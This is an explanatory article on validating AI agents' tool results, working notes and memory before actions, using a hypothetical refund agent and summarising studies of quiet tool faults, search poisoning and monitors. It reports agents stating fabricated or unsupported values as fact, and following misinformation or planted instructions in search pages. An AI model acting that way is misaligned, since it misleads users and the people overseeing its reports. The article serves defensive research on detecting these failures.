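# Checking tool results, plans and memory in AI agents before they act

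## What an agent's intermediate state is and how it leads to action

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it has finished a task. The language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, only produces text. Tools act on that text by searching the web, querying a database, editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Between the user's request and any of these actions, the agent gathers and writes a lot more text, which the model reads to choose each step. This text is the agent's intermediate state. If one line of it is false, even a competent model that reasons well from it can take a wrong action, such as making a payment that nobody owed.

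### The agent loop

The model outputs a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments, and ordinary code carries it out. *How tool use works*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own".

The application sends the model the user's request and a list of the available tools. The model may write a plan first. It then either requests a tool call or writes a final report to the user, which ends the task. If it requests a call, the application runs the tool, appends the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which chooses again.

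*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each new prompt repeats the previous one unchanged and adds the newest result at the end. A false statement that enters at the second step is therefore usually still in the prompt at the twentieth, and the model has read it at every step in between. The final report is also text, and a message such as "I added the file" ends the turn whether or not the file exists.

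*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) has a model alternate between written thoughts, actions and observations in a loop. Each thought changes the model's context but not the environment, so the environment returns no observation that could correct it.

*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent designs, describes a loop in which the model proposes an action and a verifier checks it before any tool runs. The loop in Anthropic's documentation goes straight from request to execution, which leaves the checking to whoever writes the application.

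### Tool results, working notes and memory

Intermediate state comes in three kinds, which differ in who writes them, how long they last and how they reach the model.

A tool result is whatever an API (the interface through which one program calls another), a database, a search engine or a file system returns. Software outside the model writes it. It enters the context directly after the call and normally stays until the task ends, but Anthropic lets developers clear old results, leaving only a record that each call happened.

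Working notes are the plan, reasoning and progress record that the agent keeps during one task. The model writes them, and they enter the context because its earlier output is part of the next prompt. Codex also has a dedicated tool for updating the plan. Notes last as long as the task does, and they sometimes replace the results they came from. A model can read only so much text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. In the early implementation that Bolin describes, the model wrote a summary and later turns started from that. The tool result has then become a working note, because the database's output is gone and only the model's account of it remains.

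Memory is information stored outside the model and returned to it in later tasks or sessions. Often the agent wrote it weeks or months before. In the customer service example in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model calls the tool to view its memory directory before it starts work on a ticket, and the application returns the contents as a tool result. An old note therefore reaches the model in the same format as a live database reading. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with persistent state, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) note that, as a result, a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because it ranks higher in retrieval and nothing marks it as expired.

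### A refund agent

In a hypothetical case, an online shop uses an agent to answer customers. The shop refunds an order in full if the parcel has not arrived ten days after dispatch, and a human supervisor must approve any refund above $100. At noon on 14 March, a customer writes that her parcel never came and asks for her $120 back. The agent looks up the order, checks the delivery status, reads a note from an earlier case, writes a plan and issues the refund, and a false statement can enter at any of these steps.

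| Stage | What enters the context | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "My parcel never came" | A neighbour took the parcel in |
| Order lookup | Order 5512, $120, dispatched 2 March | The result omits a $40 credit that the shop has already given |
| Delivery status | "In transit, last scan 9 March" | The tool reads a copy from midnight, and the courier came this morning |
| Memory | "11 February: supervisor approved refund above $100, order 4471" | The supervisor had only asked for more details |
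| Plan | "Parcel missing, approval on file, refund $120" | No tool result established that the parcel was missing |
| Payment result | "Request accepted" | The bank rejects the transfer an hour later |
| Final report | "You have received your refund" | The money has not arrived |

Several of these are quiet faults, meaning tool failures that return a well-formed but wrong or incomplete result. The last two rows concern differences between what the agent has recorded and the actual state of the world. *CarryOn* (2026) makes the same distinction in its instructions for labelling agent histories, which treat a successful API response as evidence that the call returned, but not as proof that the goal or all the side effects are complete.

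Suppose the delivery status is out of date but everything else is in order. The courier left the parcel on the doorstep at ten, but the customer is at work and does not know. The tracking tool returns its copy of the status from midnight, "in transit", so the agent writes in its plan that the parcel has not arrived twelve days after dispatch and a refund is due. It then calls the payment tool with the correct order number, amount ($120) and customer's card. The call would pass both a format check and a check that the refund does not exceed the original charge, because the false statement that led to the call is in the plan and not in the call itself.

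*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) models an agent that cannot observe the true state of its environment, *s*, and keeps only a belief about it, *b*. The agent forms a plan, *p* = Φ(*b*, *g*), from the belief and the goal *g*, then forms an action, *a* = E(*b*, *p*), from the belief and the plan. But the next state of the environment follows a probability distribution T(*s*, *a*), which depends on the true state. The agent selects the refund because it believes the parcel is missing, but the result depends on the true state, in which the parcel is on the doorstep.

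*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) offers a way to determine whether an agent could have known that a claim was true. Let σ be the set of all states of the world that could have produced what the agent observed, and let a claim φ be the set of states in which it is true. The evidence shows that the claim is true if σ lies wholly inside φ, and false if the two sets do not overlap. Otherwise the claim is open. A midnight copy reading "in transit" is consistent with the parcel still being in a depot and with the courier having delivered it at ten. The claim that the parcel had not arrived by noon was therefore open, but the plan recorded it as a fact.

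Such faults are hard to trace because they tend to appear some way from where they began. In *SHIELDA*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 55 studies and sorted 36 types of failure under 12 parts of an agent's workflow, including memory, planning and tools. They criticise existing error handling for treating a failure where it appears, during execution, and missing its cause in the earlier reasoning.

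### Four questions about a statement

An agent's intermediate state can be checked for whether it is correct, complete and still current, and whether its source is allowed to authorise the action. The same piece of state can pass one of these checks and fail another, and a test designed for one may be useless for another.

The order lookup in the table is current and correct in every field it returns, but it omits the $40 credit, and rereading the fields would not reveal that. The delivery status was accurate at midnight but out of date by noon. Calling the same tool again would return the same midnight copy, so the agent would need the courier's live record. *From Evidence to Effect* (2026) notes that even a sound decision can go stale if a permission or an approval changes before the decision takes effect.

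Suppose the February note is correct, complete and current. The supervisor did approve the refund, the note gives the date and order number, and nobody has withdrawn the approval since. The note still does not permit a refund on order 5512, because the supervisor approved a refund on order 4471. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) makes this a general rule. Evidence belongs to the entity and the state it describes, so one person's authorisation or one charge's amount cannot support an action on another person or charge, even where the values match. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026), which describes an agent for deceptive websites, never treats retained evidence as a source of authorisation. That is strict, since a supervisor could grant a standing approval, but the agent should then look up the approval where the shop keeps it, not in its own notes.

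More careful reading does not solve the authority problem, as *From Evidence to Effect* argues. If two writers have permission to change different parts of a workspace, swapping their permissions reverses the right decision about a proposed change, even when every visible byte stays the same. A planner that sees only the bytes is therefore right half the time across the two cases, which is no better than guessing.

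Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) classes tool results, documents and search results as "conversational inputs", and the model should treat any instructions in them as information, not as commands. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that gives each instruction an authority level. If the courier's record contained the comment "refund this customer at once", the refund agent could take into account that somebody had typed it, but the comment would not give the agent any more permission to pay.

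### Unsafe actions and irreversible ones

A wrong answer is a false statement that the reader may notice or ignore. If the refund agent tells the customer that her parcel is still in transit, she goes home and finds it on the step. An action's preconditions are the facts that must be true before the agent takes it. The action is unsafe when a precondition is false or when nothing the agent has observed shows that it is true.

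Under this definition, a good outcome does not make an action safe. *From Evidence to Action* gives the example of a refund: the full facts may permit the payment, and the payment may succeed, although the agent never established what it needed to know. If the parcel really had gone missing, the customer would get money the shop owed her, but the agent would have taken the same steps if the parcel had been on her doorstep. The definition therefore counts lucky successes as failures. For a check before the action, there seems to be no alternative, because the outcome is not yet known while someone can still stop the payment.

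How much an unsafe action matters depends partly on whether it can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates the agent's context, which a developer can always roll back by cutting text, from the agent's effects on the world. It then sorts actions by those effects. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file is reversible, because deleting it restores the earlier state exactly. Sending an email is compensable, because the agent cannot unsend it but can send a correction. An action is irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive, as with a settled financial transaction. *Task-State Governance* (2026) also classes completed financial settlements as irreversible.

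Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration, and the shop's refund meets only the first. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full, and the shop has done so in its ledger. The party that acted must already be able to write the old state back without another person's help, but the shop needs the customer's consent to charge her card again. Finally, no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the change, but the customer has the money and may have spent it, so the shop can at best ask for it back. Waghmare and Sufi also point out that permission to call a tool does not establish whether anyone can undo a mistake, so an agent authorized to issue refunds may have no means of recovering one.

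### Validation

Validation checks a statement or proposed action against something other than the agent's own confidence. This can be a second data source, a new observation of the environment, a rule in ordinary code, or an answer from someone authorized to give it.

Excluding confidence matters because the easiest check is to ask the agent whether it is sure. *SafeCommit* (2026) describes a case where that check may not help. An agent has to delete temporary files and email a notice, and its memory lists the directory as disposable and the recipient as approved. Three situations are consistent with what it has seen. In one, both entries are still correct. In another, someone has since started using the directory for shared results. In the third, the recipient's entry is out of date or an attacker planted it. Asking the agent whether it is sure does not distinguish between these situations.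 Targeted probes can, and the agent needs them only for facts that affect whether an action is safe. It may then send the email, move the files to a holding area instead of deleting them, or pass the decision to a person.

A second language model that reviews the first one's plan is a borderline case. It is independent of the agent's confidence and might detect that no tool result showed the parcel was missing. But if it reads only the same transcript, it has no more evidence about the doorstep than the agent had.

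*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* allows an agent to act on a request when the evidence shows that what the request assumes is true, when the user has resolved the doubt, or when the agent has disclosed the doubt while the action is still reversible. In the refund case, the customer is at her desk and cannot say what is on her doorstep, and disclosing the doubt does not help once the payment has settled. The remaining options are to check the parcel against the courier's live record and the approval with a supervisor. The shop can enforce both checks with an action gate, which is code outside the model that blocks the payment call until the stated conditions hold.

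## Tool results that are wrong but look right

A loud fault is a tool failure that comes with an explicit error. A quiet fault returns a result in the expected format, but some of the content is wrong or missing. The online shop's agent could encounter both. Loud faults can still be dangerous. A payment may have gone through even though the call timed out, but the agent at least has an error message to read.

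| Fault | What the agent receives | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | "504 Gateway Timeout" | Loud |
| Renamed parameter | "Unknown argument: order_id" | Loud |
| Truncated query | 20 of a customer's 35 orders, with no sign that more exist | Quiet |
| Changed number | An order total of $102 instead of $120 | Quiet |
| Misleading search result | A web page with the wrong delivery times for a courier | Quiet |

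The search result is a borderline case, because the search engine worked as designed and the error is in the page it found. But the agent has the same problem, because nothing in the result marks it as false.

Quiet faults also occur in ordinary software that nobody has tampered with. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a database tool that returns at most 20 documents. Its output begins "Found 20 document(s)" even when 4,772 documents match, and the agent reviews only those 20. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined a deployed system in which software between the tools and the model had shortened 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, about a third. Among the shortened results, one field reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in only 4.7%. In both cases the tool had found the data, but some of it was lost before reaching the model. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction*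 (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse collection of scientific tools, treats a quiet fault as a property of the whole chain from agent to tool.

### How often agents notice

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how often agents notice each kind of fault. The study used 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use, in settings such as file systems, stock trading and travel booking. Software placed between the agent and its tools injected one fault per trial, from four types:

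- A timeout returned a timeout error.
- A missing tool produced a message that the tool was unavailable.
- Schema drift rejected the call for an unknown argument, as if someone had renamed a parameter.
- Silent corruption let the call succeed but altered the result, for example by moving a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping an item from a list.

A fifth condition had no fault. Each fault occurred once, usually early in the task, and later calls worked normally, so the agent had a chance to recover.

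The six models formed three pairs. Each pair had a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, and a related model that does not. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. Each model ran every task twice in every condition. The Claude pair then repeated the whole set with an extra line in the prompt, which brought the total to 1,920 trials. The fault never occurred in 226 of these, mostly because the agent never called the affected tool, and the analysis covers the other 1,694.

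A separate language model scored detection by reading the tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, then judging whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It had no information about which trials contained a fault. Its scores matched Kraishan's on 85.9% of the 92 trials that Kraishan also coded by hand.

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud fault and 58.8% of trials with a quiet one. The rates for the three loud faults were within one percentage point of each other, although these faults call for quite different responses. Timeouts and corruptions occurred at the same median step, so timing does not explain the gap between loud and quiet faults.

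Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of the fault-free trials in which the tool call had succeeded, so some of the reports counted in the 58.8% for quiet faults must be ones they would have made anyway. If agents make such reports at the same rate whether or not the result is wrong, they detected (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8), or about 44%, of the quiet faults. The same correction lowers the figure for loud faults only to 88%.

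The baseline also matters when acting on the agent's doubts. If the shop called a supervisor whenever its agent reported a problem, and the agent behaved like these agents, supervisors would be investigating about a quarter of the correct results.

These rates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for quiet faults runs from 45.7% to 71.2%, and an agent that noticed a fault but wrote nothing about it counts as having missed it.

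Kraishan also compared the final state of each environment with the state the same model reached without a fault. Agents vary so much between runs that the final states of two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time. The figure was 60.4% after silent corruption, which is within normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered it, to 39.9%. This comparison may understate the harm from silent corruption, because it detects only changes to files and accounts and misses a wrong number that the agent reads and passes on to the user.

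### Wrong answers from partial data

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, 2026) graded what agents told the user. They built 30 tasks around real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine types of fault. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. A judge model compared each final answer with the known truth and classed it as correct, an honest failure, or a fabrication, meaning that the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact.

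Across 2,100 faulted runs, agents answered correctly in 45.6%, admitted failure in 37.1% and fabricated in 17.3%. When a tool denied access to a file, agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs and admitted failure in 78.1%. When a tool returned truncated but plausible data, they fabricated in 38.3%, and this was the worst fault for all four models. Even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with truncated data, compared with only 5.5% of its runs overall. The 38.3% is probably an underestimate, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault was triggered, it had no effect: the call had returned something that could not be degraded, such as a single row.

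One agent had to add up revenue across all the rows of a data set. The read returned only half the rows, with no error. The agent summed them correctly and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The true total was $48,750, so the answer was about a third too low.

Every figure the agent used was real and it added them correctly, so redoing the sum or tracing each figure back to the tool result would find nothing wrong. The monitor that Kaynar and colleagues built to check answers caught few errors of this kind. Only the claim that the total covered "all rows" was false, and the agent could not tell from the result whether the table ended there or continued. It also could not have corrected the total by estimating. Doubling $32,000 gives $64,000, which is $15,250 too high, because the half of the rows it received held about two thirds of the revenue. The agent needed a fact from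 outside the result, such as the number of rows in the table.

"Fabrication" is a strong word for this, since the agent invented no figure, but the distinction matters little to anyone relying on the total. The refund agent makes the same mistake on a smaller scale if its order lookup omits the $40 credit and it refunds $120 instead of $80.

Partial data might lead to more false answers only because it happened to occur in harder tasks or more important calls. To test this, Kaynar and colleagues varied only the returned content and kept the task, tool and point of failure the same. They ran each version on 27 tasks, three times with each of the four models.

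| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents fabricated more than twice as often after receiving partial data as after a denial. After an empty result, which also carries no error message, they fabricated only slightly more often than after a denial. The lack of an error therefore seems to do less harm than the presence of plausible material to build on. The effect of partial data varied by model, from a fabrication rate of 25% against 0% after a denial for DeepSeek-V4 to 37% against 33% for Llama 3.1 8B.

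Agents rarely questioned partial or malformed data. In 91% of the runs with such data, they repeated the faulty call at most once. Repeating it would not have helped here, because the fault persisted, but the agents could not have known that.

### Whether reasoning helps

The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of reasoning. Kraishan compared each reasoning model with its non-reasoning counterpart on the same tasks and faults. Across 450 matched pairs of trials, the reasoning models reported a problem 9.3 percentage points less often, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally often. Kaynar and colleagues reran their experiment with agents that had to output each action without writing any reasoning first. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% on partial data, while the share of correct answers stayed the same.

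Kraishan's non-reasoning models could still write ordinary text between tool calls, so the study compares some written reasoning with more of it, while Kaynar and colleagues compare some written reasoning with none. Both results can hold if a little reasoning helps and a longer thinking phase adds no further benefit.

The two studies also measure different outcomes. Kraishan scored what the agent wrote straight after the fault, while Kaynar and colleagues scored the final answer, which an agent can get right without ever mentioning the fault. Under Kraishan's scoring, a model that spotted the fault and tried something else without comment would count as having missed it. The reasoning models did change course more often, so this might explain part of the gap, but Kraishan's study cannot show that it does.

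Kraishan's result is a reason not to pay for a reasoning model expecting it to report more faults. But it rests on three pairs of models, and only the Qwen3 pair shows a large and reliable difference, of 16.6 points. The Claude difference of 6.2 points was not significant across all of that pair's fault trials, and the DeepSeek difference of 4.0 points could be chance. Kaynar and colleagues' result is a reason to let an agent write down its reasoning before it acts. It does not show that this is enough, because agents that reasoned in writing still fabricated in 38.3% of runs with partial data.

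### Results on newer models

Most of the models in these two studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3, on e-commerce tasks. Each model took over half-finished tasks from the same recorded histories. There were 167 of these histories, each in three versions, with one value either correct, plausible but wrong, or replaced by a visible failure.

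The models completed 72% to 83% of tasks when the tool returned the correct value, 51% to 56% when it failed openly, and only 28% to 40% when it returned a plausible wrong value. A wrong value was therefore worse than no value. The models noticed 21% to 34% of the wrong values, and Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the most.

This figure is well below Kraishan's 58.8%, but it does not show that newer models are worse at noticing faults. Zhang and colleagues counted a fault as noticed only if the agent identified it and acted on it. Their agents were also given a history they had not produced, which may have made them less likely to question it.

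Wrong categories were harder for agents to notice than wrong numbers. Agents noticed a category that was too broad or too narrow in 10% of runs, compared with 34% for a number that had moved into a neighbouring range. In one illustration, a user mainly watches local football, and one of the videos mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. After an update, the profile tool returns "blockchain" as the user's interest. This is a valid category, and it looks wrong only when compared with what the user watches.

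Agents that noticed a faulty tool result often still failed. Zhang and colleagues designed every case so that calling the original tool again could recover the right value. Agents that noticed a fault and called the tool again succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 39% for agents that noticed a fault but didn't repeat the call. Some agents obtained good data and then introduced errors themselves. For example, one merged two topics when told to select one of them.

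Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, studied a similar error in data analysis. In their example, store B had the highest revenue, $450,000, but the altered result lists that amount under store A. The altered result would pass a check that the amount is positive and within a normal range. On 34 numerical tasks run in three agent frameworks, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both solved at least 97% when the tool results were unaltered. With altered results, GPT-5.4-mini solved between 32% and 62%, depending on the framework, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved between 68% and 85%, which suggests that the choice of model matters.

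### Recovering from a fault

An agent can recover from a fault by retrying, finding another route or stopping in time. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma et al., 2026) measures this with ToolMaze, a test of 400 tasks that use 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault, which are loud or quiet and temporary or permanent. A temporary fault disappears on the second call. A permanent one requires the agent to use a different tool or, if there is none, to say that the task cannot be done. An agent counts as having recovered if it responds in the way the fault requires.

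The nine models included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a prompt that warned them about tool failures, they recovered on average from 81% of temporary loud faults and about 28% of temporary quiet ones. For permanent faults, the averages were 38% and about 18%. The gap for temporary faults is more informative because calling the tool again fixes both kinds. An agent that retries after an error message but not after a corrupted result most likely didn't notice that the result was wrong.

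Larger models recovered more often, but recovery improved slowly with size. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in completing tasks without faults and only 4.9 points in recovery, though six models is a small sample for identifying a trend.

*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on a wider range of tasks, divided into ten sets. Performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points. The test was deliberately harsh, with up to a 40% chance that a call would fail. It mixed six loud faults with three quiet ones, so it gives no separate estimate of the damage from quiet faults.

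### Asking the agent to check

The extra line in Kraishan's second set of trials told the agent to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what it expected, but detection barely changed. It rose by 0.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking and by 2.5 points with thinking, and neither change is distinguishable from chance. Detection of quiet faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%, and false alarms did not change. This was one instruction tried on one family of models, so other wordings might work better.

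An earlier experiment found that a warning helps. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, arithmetic problems along with a broken calculator's output. The models tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it. A short disclaimer that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step. But those models had only a single calculation to check and could do it themselves, whereas Kraishan's agents had to notice an anomaly in the middle of a longer task.

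The warning in ToolMaze also helped. On tasks with a temporary quiet fault, it raised the completion rate from 5.75% to 27.75% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 6.75% to 43.25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both still fell far short of the 70% or more they completed without faults. The warning was more specific than Kraishan's line because it included instructions to check that fields were present and values reasonable, and an explanation of when to stop. Many of the quiet faults in ToolMaze also break physical laws or contradict themselves, so the agent can spot them from the result alone, which it can't do with half a table of revenue figures.

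The same limit appeared when Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never to make up a value that no tool had returned. The fabrication rate fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but rose from 38% to 40% on partial data. An agent that sums the rows it was given treats this as following the instruction.

Requiring a model to recheck its answer can correct errors caused by a wrong tool result if the model can find the answer without the tool. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 wrong results from mathematical tools. Haiku's accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4%, and Sonnet's fell from 100% to 81.5%. When the software sent every answer back for reconsideration, both models returned to 100%. When checking was optional, they often skipped it and scored between 79% and 85%. The 31 problems were easy enough to solve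 without the tool, and the tool gave the right result if the model called it again. Reasoning alone would not let a model correct a wrong count of the rows in a company's database.

### Unreliable search results

An agent usually searches the web because it lacks the answer, so it has little to check a page against. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents 300 test cases in which a user asks a harmless question and the genuine search results are mixed with one unreliable page written by a language model. It then checks whether the agent's answer does the intended harm, such as repeating misinformation, promoting a product or following an instruction planted in the page.

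The 17 models differed widely in how often they gave harmful answers. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 90.5% of cases when it received the results of a single search, 77.8% when it could run up to three searches of its own, and 57.4% in a research system that searches in several rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could also run its own searches, gave a harmful answer in 4.6% of cases. Reasoning models generally did better. Pages containing misinformation were the most effective at producing harmful answers, while pages with planted instructions were less effective on average.

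Dong and colleagues kept only cases that had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, so these percentages do not estimate how often search agents mislead people. In a separate sample of 8,933 highly ranked search results, they found that 4.3% came from content farms, which mass-produce shallow articles to sell advertising, or from similarly poor sites.

When Dong and colleagues forced GPT-4.1-mini to use every search it was allowed, the rate of harmful answers fell from about 50% with three searches to 37% with nine. A reminder in the prompt that pages might be unreliable did little. Using GPT-4.1-mini as a filter to judge each page before the agent saw it roughly halved the rate of harmful answers, although the filter caught only 44.2% of the bad pages. The model still relied on unreliable pages when answering a question, even though it could recognise many of them when that was its only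 task.

Later experiments suggest that one false page can be enough to mislead an agent. *DRNOISE* (2026) left the true records available to research agents and added a single plausible document with a conflicting answer. Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 points in four models that had done well without the document. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that how authoritative a misleading source seemed and how it was presented affected how often agents adopted its conclusion, while adding more misleading documents made little difference.

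## Ways to check a tool result, and what each one misses

Software between a tool and the model can check each result before the agent uses it, and some checks can run again on the agent's final answer. The table lists six kinds of check, roughly in order of the resources they need, and applies each one to the $120 refund.

| Check | An error it catches | An error it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Form | The order total arrives as the text "N/A" | The total reads $102 instead of $120 |
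| Ranges and invariants | The total reads $102, but the items add up to $120 | The $40 credit is missing, and the items still add up to $120 |
| Completeness | The ledger reports two entries for the order, but only the charge arrives | Both entries arrive, but the credit reads $4 |
| Second source | The tracking tool returns "in transit", but the courier's live record shows a delivery at ten | Two tracking tools read the same midnight copy and agree |
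| Recomputation | The agent plans to refund $120, but the charge minus the credit is $80 | The credit never arrived, so the recomputed refund is also $120 |
| Review by a model | The plan relies on an approval for order 4471 to refund order 5512 | The reviewer reads "in transit" in the same transcript and accepts it |

### Form, ranges and invariants

A form check compares a result with a schema, which lists the fields a result must contain and the type of each. The Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool declare a schema for its output. The tool's server must then follow that schema, and the program that receives the results should check them against it. The check takes a few lines of ordinary code, but it misses values that are wrong but correctly formatted, such as an incorrect amount.

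Wrong arguments that the schema allows can lead to many more wrong answers. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, intercepted an agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong but allowed value, such as another city or another patient's number. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven older models, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Where the altered call ran without an error, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. If a tool repeated the request's arguments in its result, code could easily catch this particular error by comparing the two.

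An invariant is a relation that holds in every correct result. In the shop's data, every item has a positive price and the items add up to the order total. A developer can write such rules by hand, or a program can learn them from past results. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) uses learned rules, keeping a rule only if it held in every clean example and enough examples supported it. On difficult ToolMaze tasks, these rules flagged 79.6% of quiet faults and 1.39% of correct results. They were more specific and more accurate than an earlier version that checked only the schema, which caught 55% of the faults and flagged 18% of the correct results.

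ToolMaze favours such rules because many of its faults are self-contradictory. When Panthi and Abdelfattah injected faults modelled on a published list of production incidents, the program's detection rate fell to 46% for faults not covered by the kinds of rule it had learned.

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tried the same kind of learned rule on database counts. It flagged 3.5% of the runs with a fault and 6.2% of those without one. The rule was useless here because a wrong count is usually still a plausible positive whole number.

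### Completeness

The simplest completeness check compares the number of rows received with the total the source reports. Another checks the paging flag, a field that shows whether more results exist. Either could catch a half-read table, but only if the tool reports the total or sets the flag correctly.

Many tools return no error when they ignore part of a request. Dip and colleagues asked 14 public research APIs for more records per page than they allow, and six returned a shorter page with a success code and no error. Ten of 15 APIs ignored at least one plausible but wrong filter name and returned the unfiltered count, which in the worst case was 691 times too large.

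Extra queries can test a count that comes with no warning. Let N(A) be the number of records that meet condition A. For any second condition B that is either true or false of each record,

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A).

An agent can test whether an API applies a filter by requesting the records that match, the records that don't, and all the records, then checking that the first two counts add up to the third. Suppose a customer has 35 orders, three of them refunded. A working API returns 3 refunded orders and 32 others, which add up to 35. If the API ignores the refund filter, it returns 35 orders for each query, and the first two counts add up to 70. The test takes two extra queries and no model call. But if the database wrongly marks one of the refunded orders as unrefunded, the API returns 2 and 33, which still add up to 35. The test also passes if all three queries read the same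 incomplete copy of the database.

Dip and colleagues built this test into SilentGuard, a software layer that checks tool results. SilentGuard also rejects any request with a parameter that is not in the API's published list. On nine real APIs, agents that received documentation with one wrong filter name gave a wrong count in 89.8% of runs. The parameter check alone reduced this to 21.0% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 70.8%, because the agent learned that its request was invalid and could fix it. This check cannot detect a wrong value in a valid parameter, such as a date in the wrong format.

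### A second source and recomputation

A second source is useful if its information comes by a different route, as the courier's live record does. Calling the same tool again is the weakest version of this check. Dip and colleagues tested a method that sends every call twice and uses the second response. On ToolMaze faults that affect only one call, agents using this method completed 60.4% of tasks, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. When the fault repeated on every call, they gave wrong answers in 74.4% of runs, no better than the 74.0% without any check.

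Recomputation derives the answer again from the data the agent received. It catches arithmetic mistakes and totals the agent made up, but it repeats any error in the data. It can also make a wrong answer look more trustworthy. One version of SilentGuard replaced each count that failed a check with a count obtained another way. On the faults it was designed for, 57.3% of answers were correct. On 216 tasks with six new types of fault, it released 49 wrong counts marked as verified, which a user could not have told from correct ones.

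### A monitor that combines several checks

Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor to stop agents from stating false answers after a tool fault. It checks the final answer in four stages:

1. **Grounding.** Code extracts the main values in the answer and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool result.
2. **Restating.** If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to state its result, then checks again.
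3. **Recomputation.** If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, code calculates it again from the retrieved rows and rejects an answer that differs.
4. **Drift.** A language model checks whether the answer addresses the question the user asked.

Recomputation runs before grounding can reject an answer, because a correct total may not appear in any tool result. After a rejection, the agent receives an explanation and may revise its answer once. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also checks the agent's steps after an error appears and can suggest a correction. This supervision accounts for most of the cost, averaging 6.4 model calls per run for agents that take about 11 steps.

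The monitor raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs and cut fabrications from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without its drift check, the monitor's figures were 54.7% and 13.4%, so that stage contributed to both improvements. Results varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less often with the monitor but also gave 5.7 percentage points fewer correct answers.

On truncated data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and without the drift check it did not fall. The supervising model starts after an error appears, and a truncated result shows none, so the monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs. The final checks are also little help, because the answer follows from the rows the agent received. As with the revenue total, the monitor would need a completeness check to detect the missing data.

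An early version of the monitor asked a model whether the final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones. The model could not verify its judgments because it had no independent evidence about the right answer. The later version gives the model a much narrower question, and the prompt tells it not to judge fabrication or arithmetic.

A monitor that withholds answers reduces the number of wrong ones even if it chooses at random. Gurram found that one monitor did no better than random withholding. It stopped the agent after a second tool error and withheld any answer containing a number that appeared in no tool result. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld 186 answers. The agent got 100 of those tasks wrong when it ran without the monitor, whereas 186 tasks chosen at random would have included about 130 wrong ones. Some of this difference is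 variation between runs. The number check also wrongly flagged list numbering and parts of dates. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor increased the number of correct answers, which random withholding cannot do.

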